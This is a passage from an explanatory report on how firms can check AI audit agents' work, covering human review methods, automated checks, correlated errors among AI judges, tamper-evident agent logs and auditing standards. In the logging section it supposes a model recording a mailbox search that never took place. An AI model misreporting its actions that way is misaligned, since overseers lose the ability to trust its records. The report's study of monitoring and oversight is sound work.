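According to the audit software company Fieldguide, the PCAOB has raised a concern with audit committees that new auditors may struggle to develop the skill to challenge AI. In *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, a study of seven junior auditors in Sweden, their accounts suggested that AI redirected their scepticism instead of replacing it. This is mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of skills they have never had the chance to develop. Holmstrom and Peters predict in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* that automation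 will reduce auditors' motivation and so the quality of their judgment. Their paper proposes experiments to test this but has no results yet.

Experience offers some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists, who resisted wrong suggestions best, still got most of those cases wrong. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments in which highly experienced auditors mostly ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. Such auditors may immediately recognise a suspicious contract but have no idea how the agent selected it.

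Senior reviewers may also trust AI too much. In DataSnipper's *AI Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells audit software, 79% of partners trusted AI, compared with 50% of the staff who worked with it directly. Partners may have good reasons, such as knowing what other checks exist, or they may see the work only after their staff have removed the worst mistakes.

A firm can slow the loss of skill by having juniors test some payments by hand before they see the agent's answers. This takes time, but it also gives the firm an independent check on the agent.

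### Three ways to review a report

"Manual review" can mean only reading the output, tracing each conclusion to its source, or answering the question independently before looking at the agent's answer, and these take very different amounts of work. For the sample of 40 payments, the table below keeps the earlier assumptions about tracing and testing times and adds half a minute to read each line.

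| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss | Time for 40 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the output | Contradictions, implausible figures, missing lines | False statements that fit together | 20 minutes |
| Trace each conclusion to its source | Invented documents, wrong dates, sources that don't support the claim | Evidence the agent never found, mistakes in the plan | 2 hours 40 minutes |
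| Form an independent view first | Poor searches, misread policies, omitted exceptions | Mistakes the person also makes, false or missing records | 6 hours 40 minutes |

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer caught more errors when it could look figures up than when it could only read the text, although the reviewer was an AI model and people may behave differently. The model checked short financial briefs that each contained nine figures for three companies. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure. Queen and colleagues' automated checkers also did badly with only the report, with an F1 score of 0.27 out of 1, compared with 0.965 when they had the agent's full record.

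Tracing works only if the reviewer reads enough of the source to see what each figure refers to. A reviewer who starts from the agent's citation is likely to look for support for the agent's conclusion, and may never search for the second letter that cancelled the delegation.

Auditors can avoid this problem by forming their own judgment before they see the AI's. Grant Thornton's trial uses this method, which is called cognitive forcing. The firm should have auditors write down their first answer, since otherwise they may adjust it to match the agent's without noticing. They should also work from the original policy rather than from a plan the agent wrote, because they would repeat any mistake in the plan. The trial seems to have no published results.

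Forming an independent view of all 40 payments takes as long as doing the test without an agent. A reviewer could instead form an independent view of ten payments, the four difficult ones and six chosen at random from the rest, and trace the other 30. That would take 3 hours 40 minutes. The random payments matter because the agent may have wrongly treated a difficult case as easy.

Whether thorough review is worth the time depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a missed error does. In *Counting the Bandages*, each look-up took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief therefore saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes of checking divided by the 600 minutes a missed error wasted).

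The same calculation works for the payments test. Suppose a wrong report would take the company 40 hours to correct. Tracing all 40 conclusions takes 160 minutes, so it's worthwhile if it prevents an error in more than about 7% of reports. With the error rate assumed in the third section, about 16% of reports would contain an error, so tracing would be worthwhile even if it caught only half of them. The case for tracing gets weaker as agents improve, and a reviewer who hardly ever finds an error will probably look less carefully.

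### Is imperfect review still worth having?

Human review can be useful even when it misses some errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians presumably had a great advantage, since many could remember what they had just said to the patient. An auditor who first sees payment 19 in an agent's workpaper has no such memory. The PCAOB's staff also listed better supervision and review among the reasons for the improvement at the larger audit firms in 2024.

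The value of review depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches. If an agent makes 25 mistakes in a test of 6,000 payments and the reviewer catches a third of them, about 17 remain, which is still far too many to call the report correct. Review can do harm if the firm drops other checks because a person has signed the report, or if readers assume that the signature means someone opened the evidence. A firm that relies on its reviewers should test them with seeded errors, just as it tests its agent.

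Defenders of human review also argue that someone has to be accountable. A regulator can discipline an auditor, an audit committee can ask the auditor to explain a conclusion, and a person with a reputation to lose has a reason to be careful. These are good arguments for having a responsible person, but accountability improves a report only if that person has the time and skill to find its errors. Someone who must approve 6,000 conclusions in an hour has about half a second for each, which is too little time to check them, so their signature mainly determines who is blamed for any errors.

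## Can software or a second AI check the report instead?

Nobody can properly check 6,000 conclusions in an hour, but software can run some checks on all of them in minutes. A second AI model can do other checks that require reading and judgment. Together they can remove many errors before a person sees the report. However, neither can reliably tell whether the evidence is sufficient or complete, and a second model often misses the same errors as the first.

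### Seven checks on one finding

Suppose the agent in the payments test drafts this finding:

> Three of the 40 supplier payments sampled (7.5%, worth £40,550) lacked valid approval. A deputy approved payment 19 on 17 March 2026 under a letter authorising her to approve invoices "until 13 March 2026". The payment system does not enforce approval limits.

The table lists seven checks on it, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

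| Check | What can do it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The letter exists | Fixed rules | A forged letter, or one that a later letter replaced |
| The quotation matches | Fixed rules | An accurate quotation whose next sentence changes its meaning |
| The figures recalculate | Fixed rules | Correct sums on the wrong inputs |
| Each figure and date refers to the right person, payment, period and unit | Fixed rules for database fields, a model for letters and scanned tables | A letter about another deputy with the same name |
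| The passage supports the sentence | A model, with a person for doubtful cases | Partial support that the model accepts as full support |
| The evidence suffices for the conclusion | A person | A plausible cause that nobody tested |
| The finding omits nothing relevant | Fixed rules for totals, a model to search for contrary evidence, a person to ask what is missing | Records that nobody gave the agent |

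The first three checks take so little computing that a program can run them on every statement. It looks up the letter's reference number, compares the quotation with the text, divides 3 by 40 and adds up the three amounts. A similar search of a library catalogue would probably have exposed the invented books in Deloitte's Australian report.

Scanned documents are harder to check. If the software that converts the scan to text misreads "13 March" as "18 March", the approval on 17 March looks valid and the agent passes payment 19. A quotation check against the same converted text will miss the error, so the check has to use the scanned image.

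The fourth check covers the most common error in *NumTrace*, where the right number is attached to the wrong thing. Rules work well if the approval log has separate fields for the approver's staff number, the currency and the date. If the source is a letter, a model has to work out which deputy the letter names, and whether 13 March is the day her authority ended or the day somebody signed the letter. A company can make this check much easier by keeping its delegations in a database with start and end dates.

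The fifth check would replace much of the tracing that human reviewers do. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on a similar task. Each model received a long AI-written report, or the record of a coding agent's work, and had to decide whether it met one stated requirement. People had labelled all 2,458 cases.

On the reports, the best model scored 94.7% and the human annotators averaged 94.5%. Each score is the average of two accuracies, one for requirements the text met and one for requirements it didn't. On the coding records, which were about seven times as long, the best model scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. One kind of mistake was accepting evidence for part of a requirement as enough for all of it. Checking an audit finding also requires comparing it with a separate source, so a model may do worse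 at that task.

Even so, a model with such a score could save a lot of time. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, and that the model judges 94.7% of both supported and unsupported sentences correctly. It would flag 38 of the 40, along with about 51 supported sentences. A person would read 89 sentences instead of 1,000, and two unsupported ones would remain in the reports.

The last sentence of the draft finding fails the sixth check because nobody tested the payment system's settings. A firm could catch this sentence with a rule that any statement about a system must cite a test of that system, but someone has to think of each such rule in advance. A person should also decide how much evidence is enough, because that depends on the risk and on what the audit committee will do with the conclusion.

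For the seventh check, code can confirm that the list of 6,000 payments adds up to the amount that left the bank. A model can look for anything that would overturn the finding, such as a second letter that extended the deputy's authority. It should search the mailbox from scratch instead of starting from the agent's citations. Someone who knows the company may remember that the division head was on leave until April, and ask why there is no extension. If the leave isn't in the records, neither the code nor the model would have a reason to ask that.

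### Records that make checking possible

These checks work well only if the agent records exactly what it relied on. "Delegation letter, shared drive" is a poor citation because someone may move or replace the file. A more stable citation gives the document's number, its version and the relevant paragraph. It can also include a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the letter changes the hash, so a reviewer can tell whether she has the file the agent read.

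The log of the agent's actions needs protection too. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish four levels:

- **None:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Hash-chained:** each entry is linked by a hash to the one before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow.
- **Signed:** digital signatures also let an outsider verify the log without relying on the company's own system.

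These protections help show that nobody altered an entry later, but not that the entry was true when the system recorded it. A model might record a mailbox search that never took place, so the ordinary software around the model should write the log.

Nian and colleagues argue that a trustworthy log is one of five conditions for auditing an agent. The log must also show each action in enough detail to reconstruct it, cover the whole run, including failed attempts and approvals, and make clear who or what was responsible. Finally, it must contain the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed its rules. For example, if the agent needs an auditor's permission to email accounts payable but the log has no field for permission, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule, no matter how many entries the log has.

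The researchers showed that good logging doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Their program, Aegis, inspects each action before the agent takes it and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which would add up to about two and a half minutes over 18,000 actions. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions.

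The researchers also tested whether an auditor without a log could use hidden signals in a text's wording to tell which of several agents had written each part. When they removed everything that identified the agents, the method attributed less than a quarter of the work correctly, so a firm that keeps no log can't count on reconstructing one later.

*Auditable Agents* leaves a large gap, though. The researchers tested separate parts with their own tools and never audited one deployed agent from beginning to end. They also considered only rules that software can check, such as whether an auditor approved an email, which excludes questions such as whether the evidence was sufficient.

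A complete log can still take hours to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that lets a reviewer trace a claim back through the agent's work. It copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results, groups them into steps, and connects the steps with labelled links. In the payments test, a "supports" link might connect the finding on payment 19 to the delegation letter, and a "checked by" link might lead to the comparison of dates. The reviewer could then open the original records.

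The researchers demonstrated *LEDGER* on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data, and the links led from its conclusions back through a plot and tables to the source file. The links also showed that the agent's first script had failed and how the agent repaired it. In the other session, an agent added a function to existing software, and the links showed which test covered which part of the new code. This helps an auditor, who needs to know what a test covered as well as whether it passed.

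But two demonstrations don't show that reviewers find more errors with the system, and the researchers ran no user study and reported no error rates. A model creates the groups and links and can get them wrong, so the "supports" link to the delegation letter is another claim to check. If reviewers treat it as proof, *LEDGER* could make an unsupported finding look better documented than it is.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

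Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 errors, and two checkers each miss 10% of them. The first checker leaves 100. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those, and 10 (1%) remain. If it misses almost the same errors as the first, nearly 100 (10%) remain.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. If both checkers have a miss rate of *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share of errors that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). A correlation of 0 means that they miss errors independently, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same ones. With a miss rate of 10%:

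| Correlation | Missed by both | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 29 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

The three middle values come from experiments with AI judges, models that assess answers or other models' work. Those judges' tasks differed from an audit reviewer's, so the table only illustrates how much correlation can matter.

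### How alike are different models' mistakes?

The highest of those values, 0.56, comes from some of the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At those rates, when one judge is wrong, another has roughly a 60% chance of also being wrong, rather than about 8%.

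The three judges came from three different companies, so changing supplier doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. The researchers also built ten judges from five smaller open models, using two kinds of prompt for each. These judges had an average correlation of only 0.21, but they were much less accurate. A company that chose them for their independence could easily end up with more errors.

An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern on a larger scale, across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for the models' developers and designs.

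Shared errors limit what a firm can gain from letting models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

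*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another, which is closer to the fifth check in the table of seven. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 cases, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models together scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened in fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

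Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones make different mistakes. People also disagreed on many of Kohli's cases, and several of the models are now old, so I wouldn't apply the 2.2 figure to an audit. But the same kind of limit applies to any group of checkers with correlated errors, and *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for checkers that work one after another.

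However, some evidence suggests that a second model can help substantially on some tasks. In the experiment with stated requirements, Peng, Qi and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. This is still more than chance, because two independent judges that each get 8% of cases wrong would share about 4% of their combined mistakes.

### Can a model review its own work?

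A model can miss its own mistakes even when it has the knowledge to recognise them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work. The models caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them.

AI judges may also score similar models too highly. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

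A simple precaution is to start the review in a new session, without the conversation in which the agent did the work. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between same-session and fresh-session reviews, but a second review in the same session did significantly worse than a single fresh review. A firm will probably gain little by asking its agent to check its work again.

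### Combining the findings of five models

A firm can also investigate anything that at least one model flags, instead of using a vote among the models. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* with BenchGuard, a system that checks the tests researchers use to measure AI agents. Each test has instructions, a reference solution, marking software and a computer environment, and BenchGuard uses models to look for inconsistencies between these parts. An auditor does much the same when comparing a policy, a payment log and a workpaper.

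The researchers ran five models on 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had independently revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 separate problems. The result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the models' findings:

| Method | Problems identified exactly, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 13 (54.2%) |
| Flagged by at least three models | 11 (45.8%) |
| Flagged by at least two models | 15 (62.5%) |
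| Flagged by any model | 20 (83.3%) |

Three of the remaining four problems had partial matches, and all the models missed the fourth. Most of the 24 problems involved instructions that were missing or ambiguous, so models can find omissions when another document shows what is missing. All five models also found that one reference solution dropped two samples without explanation, an omission the experts hadn't flagged.

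The five models also produced many doubtful findings. Of their 383 findings, including duplicates, 272 (71%) didn't even partially match any of the experts' problems. The researchers judged 24 of the 272 to be strong candidates for real problems, or five after removing duplicates. Another 44 were valid but minor requests for clarification. The other 204 were generic complaints about marking, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the system already supplied.

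Running all five models cost less than $15, and sorting through the unmatched findings took less than an hour. An audit firm might take longer to dismiss false alarms. Opening the evidence for each of 272 findings would take about 18 hours, at the four minutes per conclusion assumed earlier. That may still be worthwhile for a high-risk audit, but a company testing 6,000 payments every night would soon have more alerts than its staff could read.

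Deleting false alarms is also less risky than letting a reviewing model rewrite the report. In *FinancialAuditBench*, such rewrites made some workpapers worse. If the model only flags problems, a person can reject a bad suggestion before it damages a correct workpaper.

### Measuring the overlap

A firm can measure how much its two checkers overlap by planting errors in old workpapers, having both checkers review them separately, and recording which errors each one catches.

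Song's experiment shows how to read the results. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, according to Song's records. The same model reviewed them in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 reviewed them separately:

| | GPT-5.4 caught | GPT-5.4 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude caught** | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| **Claude missed** | 29 | 65 | 94 |
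| **Total** | 64 | 86 | 150 |

GPT-5.4 missed 86 of the 150 errors (57%). If its misses had been independent of Claude's, it would also have missed about 57% of the errors that Claude missed, leaving 54 that neither model caught. Instead it missed 69% of them, leaving 65. Adding GPT-5.4 therefore caught more errors, but fewer than we would expect from the two models' separate catch rates.

Claude and GPT-5.4 together caught 85 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews caught 64. But on the 145 errors that Song could compare, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model.

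I put more weight on Song's method than on the exact numbers. The original output of the Claude reviews is missing, a model planted the errors, and unaudited software was used to determine whether a reviewer had found each one. In another run, Claude caught 29 errors instead of 56.

An audit firm should plant errors of every kind, including omissions and real figures attached to the wrong period, and fill in a separate table for each kind, because a good overall result could hide a type of error that both checkers nearly always miss. The firm should also include correct workpapers to count false alarms.

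Testing a reviewer with planted errors can overstate how well it works. If the agent and the reviewer use the same model, the reviewer may catch errors that a person invented but overlook the ones the agent makes. The firm should therefore also include real mistakes that people have found in the agent's past work. This still leaves out mistakes that people missed, so the firm also needs a person to redo some audit tests from the original evidence.

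Two checkers can also miss the same error because they use the same inputs. The misread approval limit described earlier would lead both to pass payment 7, even if they were built on different models. Giving the reviewer the original scan would be more likely to catch that mistake than adding a third model that reads the same faulty text.

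## What do auditing standards and regulators require?

A firm can check an agent's report with fixed rules, a second model and a human reviewer and still violate professional standards, for example if nobody with the right authority approves the report. Most of these standards predate audit agents. They require sufficient evidence, supervision, a usable record and a person who is responsible for the result. None of the main standards requires a person to check every output of a tool, but they don't allow a firm to transfer its responsibility to the tool.

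### Internal audit

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* took effect in January 2025. They aren't themselves law, but they bind the IIA's members and certificate holders, and a regulator or a company's audit charter can extend them to a whole department. An outside assessor must check at least every five years whether the department follows them.

Internal auditors must gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information is sufficient if a competent person could use it to repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. For payment 19, the workpaper would have to let a colleague find the delegation letter and its end date, whether an agent or a junior auditor originally found the letter.

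The rules on supervision come closest to requiring manual review. The chief audit executive (the head of internal audit) or an engagement supervisor must confirm that the workpapers support the findings. The auditors and the supervisor must also review the documentation for accuracy, relevance and completeness. A supervisor can easily read every line for a sample of 40 payments and open the doubtful documents, but when there are 6,000 payments and 18,000 checks, the wording doesn't settle whether someone must read every line or may review a sample. A department that chooses sampling should explain why in its written methodology, because the outside assessor is likely to ask.

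Under the IIA's standards, the final report must be complete and accurate (free from errors and distortions). The chief audit executive must review and approve it before it is issued, and may delegate this to another qualified professional but stays accountable. Sending an agent's report straight to the audit committee would therefore break the standards, however well the agent had done in tests. Sampled review is compatible with the standards if a person still approves the report.

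The IIA's publications on AI are advisory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, revised in 2024, mainly helps internal auditors examine how their organisation governs its own AI. *The Case for Integrated Assurance*, from 2026, encourages auditors to use AI on their own evidence. Neither changes the duty to supervise the work and approve the report.

### External audit in the United States

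The PCAOB's standards bind the firms that audit US-listed companies. Under AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, the auditor needs enough relevant and reliable evidence to give a reasonable basis for the opinion. The auditor needs more evidence in riskier areas.

AS 1201, *Supervision of the Audit Engagement*, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit. The partner and the senior staff who help supervise must review the team's work to judge whether it was done, whether it achieved its purpose and whether the results support the conclusions. How closely they review it depends on the risk, the kind of work and the ability of the person who did it. The PCAOB wrote these rules for people. The natural reading is that an agent is a tool, and that the auditor who uses it has performed the test and must be able to defend that test.

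AS 1215, *Audit Documentation*, requires a record that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. The record must also show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. If a firm entered only an AI agent's name under "performed by", the record would not show who performed the work.

In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its rules on evidence and on responding to risks to cover technology-assisted analysis, which uses software to analyze electronic information. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. If a company gives the auditor electronic information it received from outside, such as a bank's payment data, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and test either the information or the company's controls over it. Auditors who use software to pick out unusual items must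 also consider whether those items point to a misstatement, a new risk or a weak control. For example, if an agent flags 126 exceptions among 6,000 payments, the auditor can't follow up only those that are convenient.

These amendments don't specifically address language models. The PCAOB staff's 2024 paper on generative AI only reported what firms had told them and set no rules. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called its guidance, published on March 30, 2026, the first from any audit regulator. If so, the PCAOB had nothing comparable by then, and no US equivalent appears to have followed. American firms can adapt the general rules to their own tools, but they can't be sure before an inspection that the PCAOB will accept a lighter review.

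### The international standards

Many other countries, including the UK and Australia, base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which bind auditors where a country's law or regulator adopts them. ISA 500, *Audit Evidence*, resembles the US rule. Under it, auditors who use information that the company produced, such as its list of payments, must consider whether it is accurate and complete enough for the purpose.

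ISA 220, the standard on managing the quality of an audit, treats software as a resource and allows only people on the engagement team. The partner must be involved throughout the audit, review the working papers on significant matters and judgments, and decide before signing whether the team has enough evidence. The review is selective by design, because a partner on a large audit could not read the whole file. The standard's explanatory material lists automation bias as an obstacle to professional scepticism.

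ISA 230, *Audit Documentation*, requires auditors to record who did the work, who reviewed it, and the extent of the review. According to its explanatory material, not every workpaper needs its own evidence of review. A firm can therefore review an agent's work selectively, but it can't call this a full review.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Must a person check every output? | What a person must do |
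|---|---|---|---|
| IIA standards | IIA members, certificate holders and departments bound by a charter or regulator | No, but the supervisor must review the documentation | Approve the final report |
| AS 1105, 1201 and 1215 | Auditors of US-listed companies | No | Supervise according to risk and record who did and reviewed the work |
| ISA 500, 220 and 230 | External auditors in countries that adopt them | No | Review significant matters and decide whether the evidence suffices |
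| FRC's 2026 guidance | Nobody; it advises UK audit firms | It depends on the use | Judge how much review each use needs |

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026), which writes the ISAs, proposed changes in August 2026 to ISA 500 and to the standards on responding to risks (ISA 330) and analytical procedures (ISA 520). The drafts would redefine audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthen the requirements on relevance and reliability, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The drafts are still based on principles and have no separate rules for AI. Comments were due by December 15, 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final versions. The existing standards apply until countries adopt the new ones.

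The IAASB also held round tables with 243 participants, who considered the existing quality standards sound but wanted more practical help applying them to new tools, according to its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). The IAASB has since published the first of four guides to AI-enabled tools. The guides add no requirements. Grant Thornton Malta expects the next ones, on checks before deployment and on use during an audit, in 2027.

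### The FRC's three risks

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* goes further than any of these standards in explaining when a firm might reasonably check less. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the FRC created no new auditing standards and only explained how the existing ones apply. The guidance isn't binding, but firms have good reason to follow it because the FRC also inspects their audits.

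The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three categories. The first is **deficient output**, which covers invented content, omissions and the other faults described earlier.

The second is **misuse of output**, where the tool works properly but a person misreads the result or its place in the audit. For example, a firm may design a tool to suggest risks for an auditor to consider, but the auditor may treat its list as the finished risk assessment. Correcting the tool wouldn't help, so the FRC recommends training, review by colleagues and outputs that include an explanation of their basis.

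The third, **non-compliant methodology**, is the least obvious. The tool works and the staff follow the firm's manual, but the method in the manual doesn't meet auditing standards. Suppose a firm replaces the close inspection of 40 payments with a scan of 6,000 log entries and counts the scan as stronger evidence because it covers everything. The scan may tell the auditor less about each payment, yet a reviewer would find no error in the workpapers. The FRC allows the new procedure to be less persuasive than the old one, provided the firm doesn't overstate what it shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

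### Four sources of confidence

The FRC describes four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output.

The first stage is **design**, when a firm can set the agent's steps in advance, split a hard task into smaller ones, make the model cite a numbered passage for each statement and give it rules for referring doubtful cases to a person. The firm also needs to control updates, because a supplier may change a model without the audit team noticing.

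**Certification** is the firm's own process for approving a tool. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising minutes wouldn't cover testing payments. The firm examines the tool's information sources and structure, then tests its output. It usually can't inspect a language model's training data or inner workings, so the tests matter more than they would for ordinary software. They may include normal and unusual cases, as well as cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence.

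A firm may recertify a tool after an update that materially changes its performance, a change of use, a revised standard, a run of errors or the passage of time. It may also release a tool to a few teams before full certification. Those teams often still carry out the ordinary procedures in full alongside the tool, as KPMG did in Project Exponential.

**Staff education and governance** determine who uses the tool, when and how. A firm might require auditors to use prompts that specialists have written and tested. The FRC suggests tighter control where errors could seriously harm the audit, where small changes in wording alter the results, or where reviewers can't reliably spot mistakes.

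The last source is **human review and oversight**. Reviewers need to be competent enough to recognise an error, and may have to form their own view before reviewing. Oversight means approving the agent's work at set points while the agent is still working.

More of one kind of activity can justify less of another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and the staff know how to use it, the firm may review its output less extensively. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and the firm may need more review. The FRC thinks some activity of each kind may still be appropriate for every tool. It doesn't specify how much of one kind can replace another or set a maximum error rate, and leaves both to professional judgment.

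The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors in a tool's output if the procedure still reduces the overall risk of a wrong opinion more than the alternatives would. If only six of the 6,000 payments lack approval, the sample of 40 will probably contain none of them, but an agent that tested every payment and missed a third of the bad ones would still find four on average. This is a strong argument for using the agent, provided someone deals with the false alarms and the firm doesn't claim the agent found everything.

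The framework's weakness is that the four sources can fail together. If the certification team never tests the tool on expired delegation letters, the training won't cover them and reviewers may not look for them. An occasional test by someone who wasn't involved in building or certifying the tool would help more than further training based on the same tests.

### Board minutes and sales contracts

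The FRC's two worked examples, both about a hypothetical firm, reach opposite conclusions about whether a person must check each item.

In the first, a tool summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors identify risks. It divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. It is prompted to include a matter when in doubt and to cite the passage behind each statement. The firm tests it on companies of different sizes and sectors.

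Auditors must still read the minutes themselves. They must also look more closely at the cited passages where the summary contradicts what they know about the company or affects their assessment of its risks. The firm considered whether a more complex tool would allow a lighter review, but it doubted that current models were consistent enough and judged that having auditors read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the same confidence. Because auditors read the originals, the firm can certify a tool that makes more mistakes than it would otherwise accept.

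In the second example, a tool helps auditors choose which sales contracts to test when they check whether a company has recorded revenue properly. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk. Some are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract above a certain length, while others need interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. The model uses a separate prompt to assess each term that needs interpretation, and ordinary software then turns the results into a score. The auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

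Here auditors only consider whether the selection as a whole fits what they know about the company, and answer questions the tool refers to them. The firm relies on certification instead of requiring anyone to check each contract's score. It tests each prompt separately and tries contracts from different sectors, including some deliberately ambiguous ones to see whether the tool asks for help. It also checks the weights and the threshold with its accounting specialists.

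| | Board minutes | Sales contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool produces | A summary that informs the risk assessment | A selection of contracts to test |
| Check on each item | Auditors read the minutes | None by default |
| Main reason to trust the output | Tests and comparison with the original | Performance in tests |
| What people do next | Assess the risks, using other procedures too | Test the selected contracts |
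| Likely harm from an omission | The auditors overlook a risk | A risky contract goes untested |

The second example is more permissive because people review the contracts the tool selects. Other procedures also cover the same revenue. But if a company has 800 contracts and the tool selects 60, testing those 60 won't reveal a badly misstated contract among the other 740. The FRC tells auditors to watch for signs of trouble in the unselected contracts, which is sensible but hard to do without opening any of them. The firm could also test a few contracts chosen at random from the 740.

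A company could redesign the payments test in the same way. The agent would score all 6,000 payments, and internal auditors would test the highest-scoring ones by hand. The report could then describe what the auditors found in those payments, but it couldn't state that the remaining payments had valid approval, because the agent's low scores would be the only evidence for that.

### How well do firms follow this approach?

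The framework relies on firms knowing how their tools perform, but in 2025 the largest UK firms didn't know enough. In June, FRC (2025) published its first AI guidance alongside a review of how the six largest firms certified new technology. The review found that the firms did no formal monitoring of how automated tools affected audit quality, as Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports. KPMG's UK head of audit quality replied that the effect was "a subjective matter" and that the firm carefully monitored adoption. Adoption figures show how many auditors use a tool, but they don't help a firm decide whether auditors can review its output less.

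According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2025), the FRC's review called for documented policies on certifying and retiring tools, continual monitoring of their effect on quality, and clear responsibility for that monitoring in global firms. Clear responsibility matters because a UK firm may use an agent that a sister firm in another country built and tested on that country's audits.

Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), auditors who trace all of a research tool's outputs back to the cited sources may need to document less about the tool itself. A firm that stops checking every output should expect to keep more records of how the tool works and why the firm trusts it. In the guidance's two worked examples, the audit file records how the team used the tool and what it did with the results, while the firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally.

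Practitioners liked the 2026 guidance but found gaps in it. In *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Daniel Clark complains that the FRC buried automation bias in a single paragraph. That is a little unfair, since the term appears in several places, but the FRC gives far more detail on designing a tool than on keeping its reviewers alert. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with suppliers, because most AI in audits comes as a feature of existing software. His colleague Ian Pay points out that smaller firms don't have the specialist teams that the FRC assumes. A small firm may be unable to certify an agent properly by itself, and full manual review could be cheaper.

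### Independence

An AI agent that works perfectly can still put an external auditor's independence at risk. On November 16, 2026, the FRC published guidance for auditors on sharing insights from AI with the companies they audit. The guidance is non-binding and doesn't forbid the practice (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). The risk is greatest when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit.

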